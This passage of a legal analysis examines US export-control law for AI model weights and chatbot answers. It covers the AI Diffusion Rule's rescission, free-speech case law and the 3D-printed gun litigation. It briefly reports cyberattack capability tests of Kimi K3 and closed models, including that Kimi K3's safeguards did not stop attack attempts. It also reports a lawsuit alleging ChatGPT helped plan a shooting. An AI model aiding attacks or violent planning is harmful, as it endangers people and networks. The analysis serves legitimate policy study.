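Sources disagree about what happened to the rule, largely because they describe different dates. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Two days earlier, Commerce said it would not enforce the rule. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, GAO, Commerce issued two versions of the press release, one in which it "announced" a rescission and one in which it "initiated" it. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the rescission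 and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

GAO decided in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect, and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that no legally valid action had exempted companies from complying. Baker McKenzie, another firm, thought the decision changed nothing for companies that were following the older rules. A company that copied covered weights to a server in Brazil that summer still formally needed a licence, but Commerce had publicly promised not to enforce that requirement.

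The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the uncertainty in November 2026 by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule in its rule on data centres. BIS said it had never enforced the earlier rule, and Morrison Foerster note that two of the earlier provisions on chips survive. Closed weights are now unlisted but still subject to the EAR's end-use rules, including the one Commerce cited against Anthropic in June. The written exemption for open weights disappeared along with the control, so developers who post weights now rely on the general exclusion for published information.

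### Who exports when the weights are open

Suppose the foundry in Brazil downloads an American model's open weights, runs them on its own computers and asks for the blade settings. The developer doesn't send the answer and may not know that the foundry exists, and nothing leaves the United States when the model replies. The EAR can reach foreign technology that contains or derives from controlled American technology, but published weights are not subject to the EAR, so they should not count as controlled technology. Probably nobody has exported anything, even if the settings match ones that would need a licence when sent from Virginia.

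The same is probably true if the Brazilian student in Texas runs the model on her own laptop. She is a foreign person in the United States who has learned controlled technology, but nobody has revealed it to her. But if she sends the settings to her family's foundry, she is exporting them.

Section 744.6 would still apply if the developer posted weights knowing that they would help a particular weapons programme. Under the ITAR, the State Department could also argue that posting the weights exported any technical data in them. But neither rule makes the developer responsible for each answer that strangers later produce with the model.

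An American cloud company that runs the same weights for foreign customers needs no licence to make the model available, because the model is public. But it sends the answers from servers in Virginia, and if one contains unpublished settings for a listed blade, the content argument applies as it would to a closed model. It makes little difference if the model is Chinese, since the EAR cover items in the United States wherever they came from.

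Who counts as the exporter then depends largely on what the cloud company sells. If it offers a finished chatbot, it has chosen the model and sends the replies, so it looks like the exporter. If it rents out only a machine and the foundry installs the model itself, the company can rely on BIS's 2009 opinion that a provider of computing power does not export the customer's results. If an American start-up rents the machine and sells the chatbot, the start-up is more likely to be the exporter than the cloud company.

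Fine-tuning an open model creates new weights, and the public status of the original weights does not extend to anything the training adds. Suppose an American engine maker trains an open model on its confidential blade designs and sends the new weights file to its subsidiary in Munich. The original weights are still public, but the new file may contain controlled technology that the subsidiary's engineers can extract by questioning the model. The engine maker is plainly the sender, and would be wise to handle the file the same way as the designs.

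If the engine maker used only published articles for the extra training, it would have a much stronger case that the tuned weights contain nothing controlled. It could also post the weights publicly, which would normally count as publishing them under the EAR, even if they contained its own unclassified trade secrets. For a military engine on the Munitions List, the State Department would expect the company to ask for approval first.

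### The case for controlling open weights

These results favour developers that give up control of their models. A company that hosts a closed model can filter answers, investigate suspicious accounts and withdraw the model, but it may be liable for what gets through. Once a company posts its weights, it can do none of this, yet it may have no export obligations at all. This difference is hard to defend if one accepts the Institute's point that a missile schematic is equally dangerous whatever its source.

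BIS's reasons for controlling closed weights apply at least as strongly to open ones. BIS worried that a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights might permanently gain the model's capabilities. Anyone can obtain open weights without stealing them, and the government cannot later recall the copies.

The usual reply is that foreign adversaries can get similar models elsewhere. The EAR already have foreign availability provisions, which allow BIS to remove or change a control when comparable items are available from foreign sources. The Institute notes that BIS applies these provisions to specific items, case by case. They fit a machine tool better than a model that can produce new controlled information in many fields. BIS nevertheless used similar reasoning in the AI Diffusion Rule, where it did not control weaker models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign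 developers offered equivalents.

By 2026 the foreign equivalents were much stronger. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that American companies such as Meta pioneered releasing open weights, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and promised to release its weights that month. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

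| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining the ability to run any code through 41 recent flaws in a browser engine | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

A human expert would need about twenty hours to get through the simulated network. An open model did it at least once, so this ability is no longer limited to closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary foreign customer of an American company would have got less out of those models than the table suggests.

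In July 2026, foreign availability was therefore a good argument against restricting American open weights at or below Kimi K3's level, because an adversary denied an American model could download the Chinese one. It was a poor argument for letting a company post weights as capable as the best closed models, because anyone could then have used them to exploit browser flaws, an ability Kimi K3 did not show. A control covering only models more capable than the best foreign open release would address both points, much as 4E091 did for closed weights. Regulators would have to raise the threshold whenever a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou chose to publish a more capable model.

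Restrictions would also affect allies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries keep open models as a hedge, because the June order showed that Washington can cut off a hosted model within days and without notice. If American companies could not post capable weights, more of those countries would depend on Chinese ones. The Institute similarly argues that broad restrictions on closed models would hurt American developers while DeepSeek and Moonshot operated without comparable rules.

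The July tests measured skill at cyberattacks, which does not establish that a model can explain how to make a turbine blade or repair a fighter. The Law Reform Institute tested for that kind of knowledge, but only in models from American developers. Its results therefore do not show whether a foreign engineer could have got the same technical data from a Chinese model. State or BIS could find out by asking a downloaded Chinese model the Institute's questions.

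## Whether free-speech law protects answers and weights

Even when an export rule covers a model's answer or its weights, a court may refuse to enforce it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and a developer would probably call it censorship if it needed the government's permission to post its weights. The June order never led to a ruling on this question, but since the 1970s judges have dealt with similar disputes over aerospace know-how, encryption programs and a program that unlocked DVDs.

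### Licences and prior restraint

A prior restraint is a rule that forbids speech unless the government permits it first. Judges distrust such rules more than punishment afterwards, because a censor can suppress speech before the public has seen it and before anyone has proved it harmful. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

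An export licence can work the same way when an engineer needs one to explain a listed process to a Brazilian colleague. The Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981) warned Commerce that courts had "almost invariably" refused to uphold schemes that require permission to speak. The exceptions mostly involve procedure. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court indicated that a licensing scheme may survive if the censor decides quickly, goes to court promptly to defend a refusal, and has the burden of proof there.

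How closely a court examines a rule also depends on what the rule targets. If it restricts speech because of the speech's content, the government must normally pass strict scrutiny by showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the rule targets something else and restricts speech only incidentally, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the restriction must go no further than necessary. Lawyers call this easier test O'Brien, after a man who burned his draft card in 1966.

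A computer program can fall under either test. A programmer can read it to learn how an encryption method works, and a computer can run it to scramble messages. The government usually says it cares only about the scrambling.

### Edler and the Justice Department memos

The leading case on technical advice concerned a tape-wrapping process, not software. Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm, agreed to help a French company with the process. The State Department refused a licence, and Edler sent the information anyway. In 1978, Judge Ely of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recorded that the company had been fined $25,000 and that Vernon Edler had received a suspended two-year sentence on condition that he spend ten weekends in a jail-type institution.

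The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial but kept the licensing rule. It interpreted the rule to cover only technical data "significantly and directly related" to articles on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended to use it for military purposes. The court decided that, with those limits, the rule controlled the conduct of helping a foreign company obtain military equipment and did not violate the First Amendment. The decision is still a precedent in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered.

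In May 1978 the Justice Department told President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, that the ITAR's licensing of technical data was presumptively unconstitutional because it covered so much protected speech. The department thought the government might be able to make the rules constitutional, at least for cryptography, by writing clearer standards and promptly asking a judge to review any refusal of a license.

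The Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) reviewed State's attempt to fix the problem, which narrowed the rules but did not add the court review. Justice thought State could require a licence from a company that contracts to help a foreign arms maker, because the advice is part of the deal, just as telling a partner how to get into the vault is part of a bank robbery. State could probably also require a licence for sales material that contains technical data. But it generally could not require one from people with no connection to a foreign enterprise merely because a listener might take the information abroad and use it to make arms. Justice's examples were a university lecturer and an engineer who discusses theory with foreign friends at home.

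In the same memo, the department rejected the argument that charging for technical information, as authors do for their books, turns it into advertising. Advertising receives weaker protection than other speech, so the government might try this argument against a subscription chatbot.

Four weeks later the department applied this reasoning to the EAR. It did not think a professor should need a licence to teach foreign students something merely because it might help them overhaul certain computer chips. In its view, Commerce could require licences only for exports "very likely to produce grave harm", such as giving an adversary data with direct military uses. Commerce could punish afterwards a much wider range of harmful disclosures, and might offer optional advice beforehand.

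These memos do not bind courts, and they concern drafts from 1980 and 1981. The current exclusions for published information, fundamental research and catalogue courses cover several of the department's examples. Still, the memos are hard for the government to dismiss, because its own lawyers wrote them while trying to preserve the controls.

An American company that adapts a model for a French missile maker is in much the same position as Edler. A company whose public chatbot helps a foundry in Brazil is harder to classify. The model responds to the foundry's own failed castings, which makes it more like a hired consultant than a lecturer. But the company has agreed only to provide a general service and may know nothing about the foundry's plans. For information with peaceful uses, the Edler ruling would require that the company have some reason to know of a military purpose.

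The government has a stronger and more recent precedent in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American human-rights group wanted to teach members of the PKK, a Kurdish organisation on the US terrorist list, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. A federal statute made it a crime to give such organisations training or expert advice. The Supreme Court accepted that the statute regulated the group's speech because of its content and applied a demanding test, but upheld the statute by six votes to three. It deferred to the government's judgment that even peaceful help strengthens a terrorist organisation.

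*Holder* allowed Congress to forbid teaching the PKK how to petition the United Nations, so Congress can presumably forbid lessons in missile repair too. But the speakers in *Holder* knew whom they wanted to teach, and the organisation was on a public list. The statute also left Americans free to say what they liked independently, including in praise of the PKK, and it punished people afterwards rather than requiring permission first. A rule that requires a licence before a model may explain a listed process to any Brazilian has none of these features.

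Judges have occasionally blocked the publication of technical information. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government argued that it could censor even public information if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The Law Reform Institute's argument about models that combine public facts is similar. But the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which has its own secrecy provisions, and on the destructive power of the bomb. A better way to cast a turbine blade would rarely threaten harm on that scale. The government dropped the case when other people published much the same information, so no appeals court ruled.

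### The cryptography cases

In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and several programmers and teachers sued. The State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export a book on cryptography but needed a licence for a diskette of source code from the book. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996), a federal trial judge, treated the source code and its comments as speech but upheld the control under the O'Brien test, because the government was trying to limit the spread of encryption products. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had changed. Other judges need not follow the opinion, though the government can still cite its reasoning.

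Daniel Bernstein had more success challenging the export controls. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. By the time his case reached the Ninth Circuit, Commerce had taken over the controls, so the court reviewed the EAR. In 1999 Judge Fletcher wrote for a three-judge panel that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

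The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly did not decide whether object code is also speech. In September, less than five months after Bernstein won, Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. They never decided it, because the government settled and let Bernstein post his work. Later courts have cited the opinion for its reasoning, but it is not binding.

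*Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds lower federal courts in Ohio, Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. Commerce had relaxed its rules by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing scheme was constitutional.

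A year later, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* showed how much that qualification could matter. Film studios had sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the copyright statute targeted the unlocking, which a person could do without understanding the code. *Corley* is binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it is probably the government's best precedent on software.

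The distinction helps the government with some answers more than others. If a model writes a working attack program, a foreign user can run it without reading it, so officials can say they object only to what it does. That argument is harder to make about the turbine-blade settings, which do nothing until the foundry's staff read and follow them, so a rule against sending them restricts the information itself. Courts that follow *Corley* could therefore apply the easier test to the attack program and a stricter one to the settings.

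### Whose speech an answer is

All these cases involved human authors. A model has no constitutional rights, so a court has to decide whether someone else's rights protect its answers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that three rights may protect them: the developer's right to speak, the user's right to speak with the model's help, and the user's right to receive information.

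*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) bases its case for developers on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgment when they select and arrange other people's posts. An AI developer makes similar choices when it selects training data, sets the model's goals and decides what it should refuse. The argument is persuasive if the government orders a company to make its model more patriotic, but less so for the blade settings, because nobody at the company chose them or knew the model would produce them.

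Developers may also hesitate to claim free-speech protection for a model's answers. A company that tells a court an answer is its own speech will have trouble denying to the State Department that it furnished the advice in that answer.

Users have a good claim that some answers are their own speech. EFF, a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argued in 2025 that a chatbot's output often reflects the instructions of the person using it. Someone who asks a model to turn her notes into a newspaper column is expressing her own views. But the foundry asks the model for settings because it does not know them, so the settings can hardly be the foundry's own message. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat a language model as a tool that amplifies human speech, even when it distorts what the user meant. They acknowledge that users may lose control of the output as models become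 more capable.

Peter Salib, a law professor, concludes in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's answer is usually nobody's speech. The Supreme Court protects corporations' speech because corporations are associations of people, but a model is not one. Its developer does not know what it will write, and a user who asks a question is not stating the answer. Salib also worries that if answers were protected, strict scrutiny could make it hard to defend even a law against models that explain how to make biological weapons, because such a law has to restrict what models produce.

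His opponents reply that the First Amendment also protects listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on Americans' right to receive the material, so the foreign authors' rights did not matter. Volokh points out, in an essay that Mark and Scher cite, that the same reasoning protects the words of dead people. If so, an American can have a right to read an answer that has no author. Mark and Scher are not fully convinced, because hearing something, such as a falling tree, does not make it speech.

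The listener's argument is me​ant for domestic cases, and it loses much of its force in export law.

The reader blocked by an export rule is usually a foreigner. The Department of Justice noted in 1981 that foreign arms makers generally have no constitutional right to receive information from Americans, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. If the reader is an engineer in Munich, a free-speech claim would therefore have to rest on the developer's own right to speak to foreigners. The department believed that Americans have that right, but a developer could invoke it only by showing that the answer is its own speech, which is the weakest part of the case for protection.

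The Brazilian student in Texas is in a stronger position because foreigners who live in the United States generally have free-speech rights. The American in Ohio has the strongest claim to receive an answer. But if she loses access because the company cannot distinguish her from a foreigner, the government can reply that its order never mentioned her.

### Garcia and the later lawsuits

The best-known ruling on chatbot output came from a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her teenage son's suicide in 2024. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, and in May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused. According to Courthouse News, Conway said the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM is a large language model, the kind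 of system behind most chatbots.

Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that chatbot output is speech, at a stage when neither side had presented evidence, though some reports treated this as a decision that it is not. According to the Free Speech Center, she also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote. An AI developer could therefore cite the ruling to support its users' rights, and the government could cite it against the developer's own claim to free speech.

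The parties settled before the court gave a final answer. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, nonetheless argues that established principles protect many chatbot outputs. Newer cases may test that view. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have a case over false statements by its AI dismissed. But courts can impose liability for defamation even when the words are plainly speech, so that ruling does not show that AI output is unprotected.

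A lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University raises a question closer to export control. The widow of a man killed in the shooting alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. If the court reaches that issue, it may have to decide whether useful instructions from a model are speech, advice or part of a product.

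### Whether weights are speech

A file of weights is further from ordinary speech than an answer is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares weights to the object code that the *Bernstein* panel declined to protect. People distribute weights so that computers can run them, and even an expert learns nothing by reading the billions of numbers in the file, whereas a programmer can learn an idea by reading source code.

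Rozenshtein argues that conveying information about the model does not make weights speech. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech. Rozenshtein also considers a better objection, that weights resemble scientific data, and replies that people mainly use weights to operate a machine, not to describe the world.

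Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Posting weights as a protest against AI regulation might be protected, though the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest. A ban on weights might also violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, just as the government could not justify banning a video game on the grounds that nobody reads its object code. In 2024 he thought this would seldom matter because most people used models in the cloud, but the models that became unavailable in June 2026 were cloud models.

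*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis 2024) makes the fullest argument on the other side. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, objects to treating all software as "code". He accepts that the government has considerable freedom to regulate the algorithms that run a model, which are instructions. But he argues that a language model's weights are data, which developers make out of human speech. Choosing the training data takes judgment, much like compiling an anthology, and the law protects anthologies even when the editor wrote none of the contents.

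He also argues that speech can be protected even if it isn't readable in its raw form. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc, but the music on it is protected. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's, so weights can carry a point of view.

Paradis is right that unreadability alone cannot determine whether weights are protected. His comparison with a compact disc is weaker, because a disc plays the same song every time, while one file of weights can produce a sonnet, a tax form or an attack program. Mark and Scher agree with Rozenshtein on weights, but think the First Amendment probably protects the human-written algorithms used to train and run a model.

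Even if weights are speech, courts would not automatically apply strict scrutiny to limits on them. Paradis would apply it to limits on a model's size, which he likens to limits on the resolution of an image. But in 1989 the Supreme Court applied a test that is easier for the government to pass when it reviewed New York City's control of the volume at concerts in Central Park, because the city wanted to reduce noise, not control what the musicians played. The government could defend a control on models that find software flaws in a similar way, as long as the control did not favour models with particular opinions, as a ban on models trained on Fox News would.

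### The Berman Amendment

Congress has protected the export of information in one statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The act, which is the basis of many sanctions, lets the President block foreign transactions in an emergency. The Berman Amendment, added in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the President from using that power to restrict "informational materials" such as books, films and news feeds. An American publisher can therefore sell a novel to a reader in a sanctioned country.

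Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, devoted five paragraphs of its complaint to the amendment. Harvard Law Review agrees that Fable 5 and its answers are arguably informational materials. A 2020 ruling by a judge of the same federal court in Washington also gave Legion's argument some support. It blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because Commerce had imposed them under IEEPA and they would have restricted informational materials.

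But Commerce based the June order on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such provision. The amendment restricts the President's powers under IEEPA and does not create a general right to export information. Legion could use it mainly to block the government from defending the order as a kind of sanction instead.

The amendment would have been more useful to Legion in the 1990s, when Congress had let the old export statute lapse and presidents kept the EAR in force under IEEPA. Karn's lawyers therefore cited it in their brief in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State*. Since 2018 the EAR have rested on their own statute, so a developer that wants to protect information from EAR controls must rely on the exclusion for published material or on the First Amendment.

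If Treasury restricted a model under IEEPA, the amendment might protect its weights better than its answers. Harvard Law Review describes the exemption in Treasury's rules as covering "preexisting" materials. A finished file of weights exists before a foreign customer asks for it, but the model generates an answer only after the customer asks.

### A content ban, an access ban and a licence to post weights

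A ban on sending listed content to foreign recipients restricts speech more openly than an access ban does, but it is probably the easiest to defend. The government can identify the information and explain the harm, and the French customer can still get recipes and tax advice. *Edler* and *Holder* support such a ban when the company knows it is helping a foreign arms maker or a terrorist group. The argument for the ban is weaker when the company knows nothing about the user, and weaker still when the information is trivial. For example, a tip about a bracket for a fighter jet's engine may meet the EAR's definition of controlled technology without posing anything close to the grave harm the Justice Department had in mind.

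The ban would also be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it penalised knowingly harmful disclosures than if it required a licence. Under a licence requirement, a company that discloses without asking permission commits an offence even if the disclosure does no harm. Either version would affect Americans too if companies could not check users' nationality.

A ban on all foreign access looks hardest to defend, at least in the form Commerce used. It covers every harmless answer along with the dangerous ones. The June letter also gave officials wide discretion and offered no prompt court review, the same faults Judge Fletcher found in the encryption rules. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write meaningful standards and a defined process for controlling advanced models. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block dangerous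 models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

With those safeguards, an access ban might survive. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, although about 170 million Americans used it. The Court accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting users' data, a concern unrelated to what people said in their videos. However, Congress had debated that law publicly, and TikTok had time to challenge it in court before it took effect, while Commerce gave Anthropic about 90 minutes.

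A licence requirement for posting weights falls between the other two, and whether it would survive a legal challenge depends heavily on whether Rozenshtein or Paradis is right. The government needs little more than a sound statutory basis if weights are only machinery, but if they are speech, making a developer wait for permission to publish them is a prior restraint. Even then, Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing scheme for model releases if it had proper procedural safeguards. They expect much more trouble for a scheme that classified AI research papers, because scientists write those to communicate with one another.

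Foreign open models would weaken the government's case for such a licence in court too. In the *Progressive* case, government lawyers gave up when the information they wanted to suppress appeared elsewhere. American officials would be in the same position once a laboratory in Beijing had posted an equivalent model.

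## What the 3D-printed gun cases settled

In May 2013 the US State Department asked Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take its plans for a printable plastic pistol off the internet. The group complied, but other people had already copied the files to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, where they remained available.

The lawsuits over 3D-printed gun files are the closest precedent for AI models, because the files let someone make a weapon with very little skill. In thirteen years, no appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment protects such files. The judges mostly ruled on procedure, such as whether to grant temporary relief and whether a court could review an agency's decision.

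### The State Department's letter

The pistol was a single-shot weapon called the Liberator. According to *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (Davis, 2016), the group began posting files in 2012 for anyone in the world to download for free. People downloaded them hundreds of thousands of times.

The State Department's letter of 8 May 2013 said that Defense Distributed "may have released ITAR-controlled technical data" without permission, and told the group to remove the files while officials decided whether they were controlled. State reasoned that the files might be technical data for firearms on the Munitions List, and that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export, so the group needed approval first. The group had little choice but to comply, because criminal penalties could reach twenty years in prison.

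Defense Distributed then asked State for commodity jurisdiction rulings on which list applied. The suggested time for these rulings under the ITAR is about 45 days, but State took nearly two years and then cleared only some of the files. For the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that the group sold for finishing metal rifle parts, State restricted only the files the machine used to make the part, not the machine or its manual.

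### The Fifth Circuit's refusal to intervene

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the State Department from enforcing its approval requirement until the case ended. A trial judge refused. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal 2–1.

To get such an order, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that its harm outweighs the government's, and that the order would serve the public interest. Judge Davis and one colleague decided the appeal on the last two points and did not consider whether the plaintiff was likely to win.

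The majority compared the harm from each possible mistake. If the court refused the order and the group later won, the government would have violated the group's rights for a few years. If the court granted the order and the government later won, every file posted in the meantime would remain online "essentially forever". The group argued that the Liberator files were already on The Pirate Bay, but it also planned to post many new files. The majority added that even a First Amendment violation "does not necessarily trump" the government's interest in national defence.

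The opinion lists the questions it leaves open:

- whether the files may be protected speech;
- how strictly a court should review the rules;
- whether posting a file for unrestricted download may be an export;
- whether the ITAR's approval requirement is an unlawful prior restraint.

Lawyers on both sides of the AI debate cite the case, but it settled none of these questions. The majority did say in a footnote that there was "no question" about the legality of posting the files if only US citizens could get them. The State Department likewise told the court that the group could have complied by checking downloaders' citizenship.

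Judge Edith Jones, who dissented, called that suggestion "ludicrous", since anyone can invent an identity online. She would have ruled for the group on nearly every point. She argued that exporting, in ordinary English, means sending goods to another country for trade, and that putting free information on an American website is publishing. She thought it absurd to leave the internet out of the "public domain" when the ITAR's list includes newsstands. She pointed out that in almost forty years State had never tried to enforce the rules against someone for posting files online.

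Her argument that is most useful for thinking about AI concerns how much a file does by itself. State said that the group's files were functional because a user could print a gun "at the push of a button". She replied that a computer-aided design (CAD) file does not direct a computer to do anything. Someone must supply a printer, materials and software that turns the design into print-head movements, and then assemble the parts. In her view, such a file differs from a blueprint "only in degree".

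Her opinion is not law, though other judges may find it persuasive. In *On Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2017), the full Fifth Circuit declined to reconsider the case.

### The settlement and the orders from Seattle

The government then reversed its position before any court could rule on the free-speech question. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019), government lawyers were still arguing in early April 2018 that 3D-printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security. Later that month, the State Department settled. It agreed to change the Munitions List temporarily so that the group could distribute the files at once, and to send a letter authorising the group to post certain files.

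Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Seattle, mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act. On 31 July 2018, within days of the files' return to the internet, Judge Robert Lasnik temporarily blocked the change. In November 2019 he set it aside because the State Department had not given Congress the required notice and had not adequately explained why files it had called dangerous were now harmless.

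Lasnik's ruling was about how State had acted. He would have had no objection if State had notified Congress and given better reasons, and nothing he decided prevents a future administration from releasing the files or requires it to restrict them. The ruling did show that an agency that has long called something dangerous may have to explain why it no longer does. Commerce gave few public reasons when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models.

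### The move to Commerce

State and Commerce tried again with full rules in January 2020. The State Department removed many firearms and their technical data from the Munitions List but kept fully automatic weapons on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) brought the removed items under the EAR.

By then 22 states and the District of Columbia were objecting. In March 2020 another Seattle judge, Richard Jones, blocked the move, but only for data and software directly related to making firearms or their parts with a 3D printer or similar equipment. So for more than a year, State still controlled the export of files for printing a semi-automatic pistol, even though Commerce controlled the export of the pistol itself.

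The Ninth Circuit lifted the block in April 2021 in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Nelson and Whaley, 2021), with Nelson writing the majority opinion and Whaley the dissent. The majority concluded that courts have no authority to review the rule changes, according to Courthouse News. The judges did not approve of the government's reasons or say that the files were speech. The files passed to Commerce on 26 May 2021, when the decision took formal effect (Federal Register, 2021).

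Anyone who challenges a decision to add AI models to a control list or remove them could face a similar problem. If Congress has barred courts from hearing complaints about an agency's reasoning, a developer would have to argue that the agency lacked the power to act or violated the Constitution. Edith Jones thought judges should read such bars narrowly enough to allow constitutional claims.

### What section 734.7(c) covers

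The transfer might have freed the files from export control, because the EAR do not normally cover technology posted on an open website. BIS therefore added an exception, section 734.7(c), which the law firm Wiley summarises in *Departments of State and Commerce Issue Final Rules Amending Export Regulations*. A posted file stays under control only if it meets every part of the exception's test.

- **It is software or technology for producing a firearm, or a frame or receiver.** The receiver is the part to which the others attach. On an AR-15 rifle, the lower receiver is the only part that federal law treats as a firearm, and it normally carries the serial number.
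- **Someone has posted it on the internet.** The paragraph qualifies the rule on published information, so it matters only for files that would otherwise be free of control.
- **It is in an electronic format "such as AMF or G-code".** G-code is a list of movements for a machine to carry out. AMF describes the shape of an object for a 3D printer.
- **It is "ready for direct insertion" into a machine that can make the item.** The machine may be a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling tool.

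Anyone who wants to post such a file publicly needs a licence from BIS. The rule keeps the approval requirement that Defense Distributed objected to, but applies it to far fewer files.

The Commerce rule does not cover a printable magazine, barrel or grip, because none of these is a firearm, frame or receiver. It does not cover a written guide to assembling a gun, because no machine can act on one. It also does not cover a design file that still needs conversion, at least if "ready" means ready at that moment. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by the gun-control group Everytown, quotes the states' complaint that the move to Commerce "would effectively deregulate" the files. That claim is too strong for G-code but nearly true for design files, which free software can convert in minutes.

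The rule's examples, which include G-code and AMF files, make its boundary uncertain. A printer can follow G-code directly, but software usually has to slice an AMF model into layers first. STL, an older and more common format, needs the same slicing, so if AMF files count as "ready", STL files arguably do too. The rule would then cover much of what people share, whereas a stricter reading would let somebody avoid it by posting the last version before the machine code.

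Defense Distributed has also distributed files at a library in Austin and on physical media. A file that reached the public only through a library would count as published under the general rule, and the exception for internet postings would not obviously keep it under export controls.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) restored its firearms rules to their state at the end of the first Trump administration, after it had written paragraph (c). In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) took over control of certain sound suppressors from the State Department's list. A suppressor is not a frame or receiver, so the 2020 wording does not clearly cover a file for printing one.

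### New Jersey and the question of when code is speech

The states also used their own laws. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable-gun files for the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files "by any means" to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The group sold the files on USB drives for a time and went back online in 2020. It now screens visitors to exclude people outside the United States and unlicensed people in New Jersey.

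The group and the attorney general spent years disputing which court should hear the group's lawsuit against him. A Texas judge sent the case to New Jersey, the Fifth Circuit held that he should not have, and the New Jersey court declined to send it back. In 2023 the New Jersey court dismissed the case because the group had not explained in its complaint what the files expressed. The court offered the group a chance to add those facts, and the group refused.

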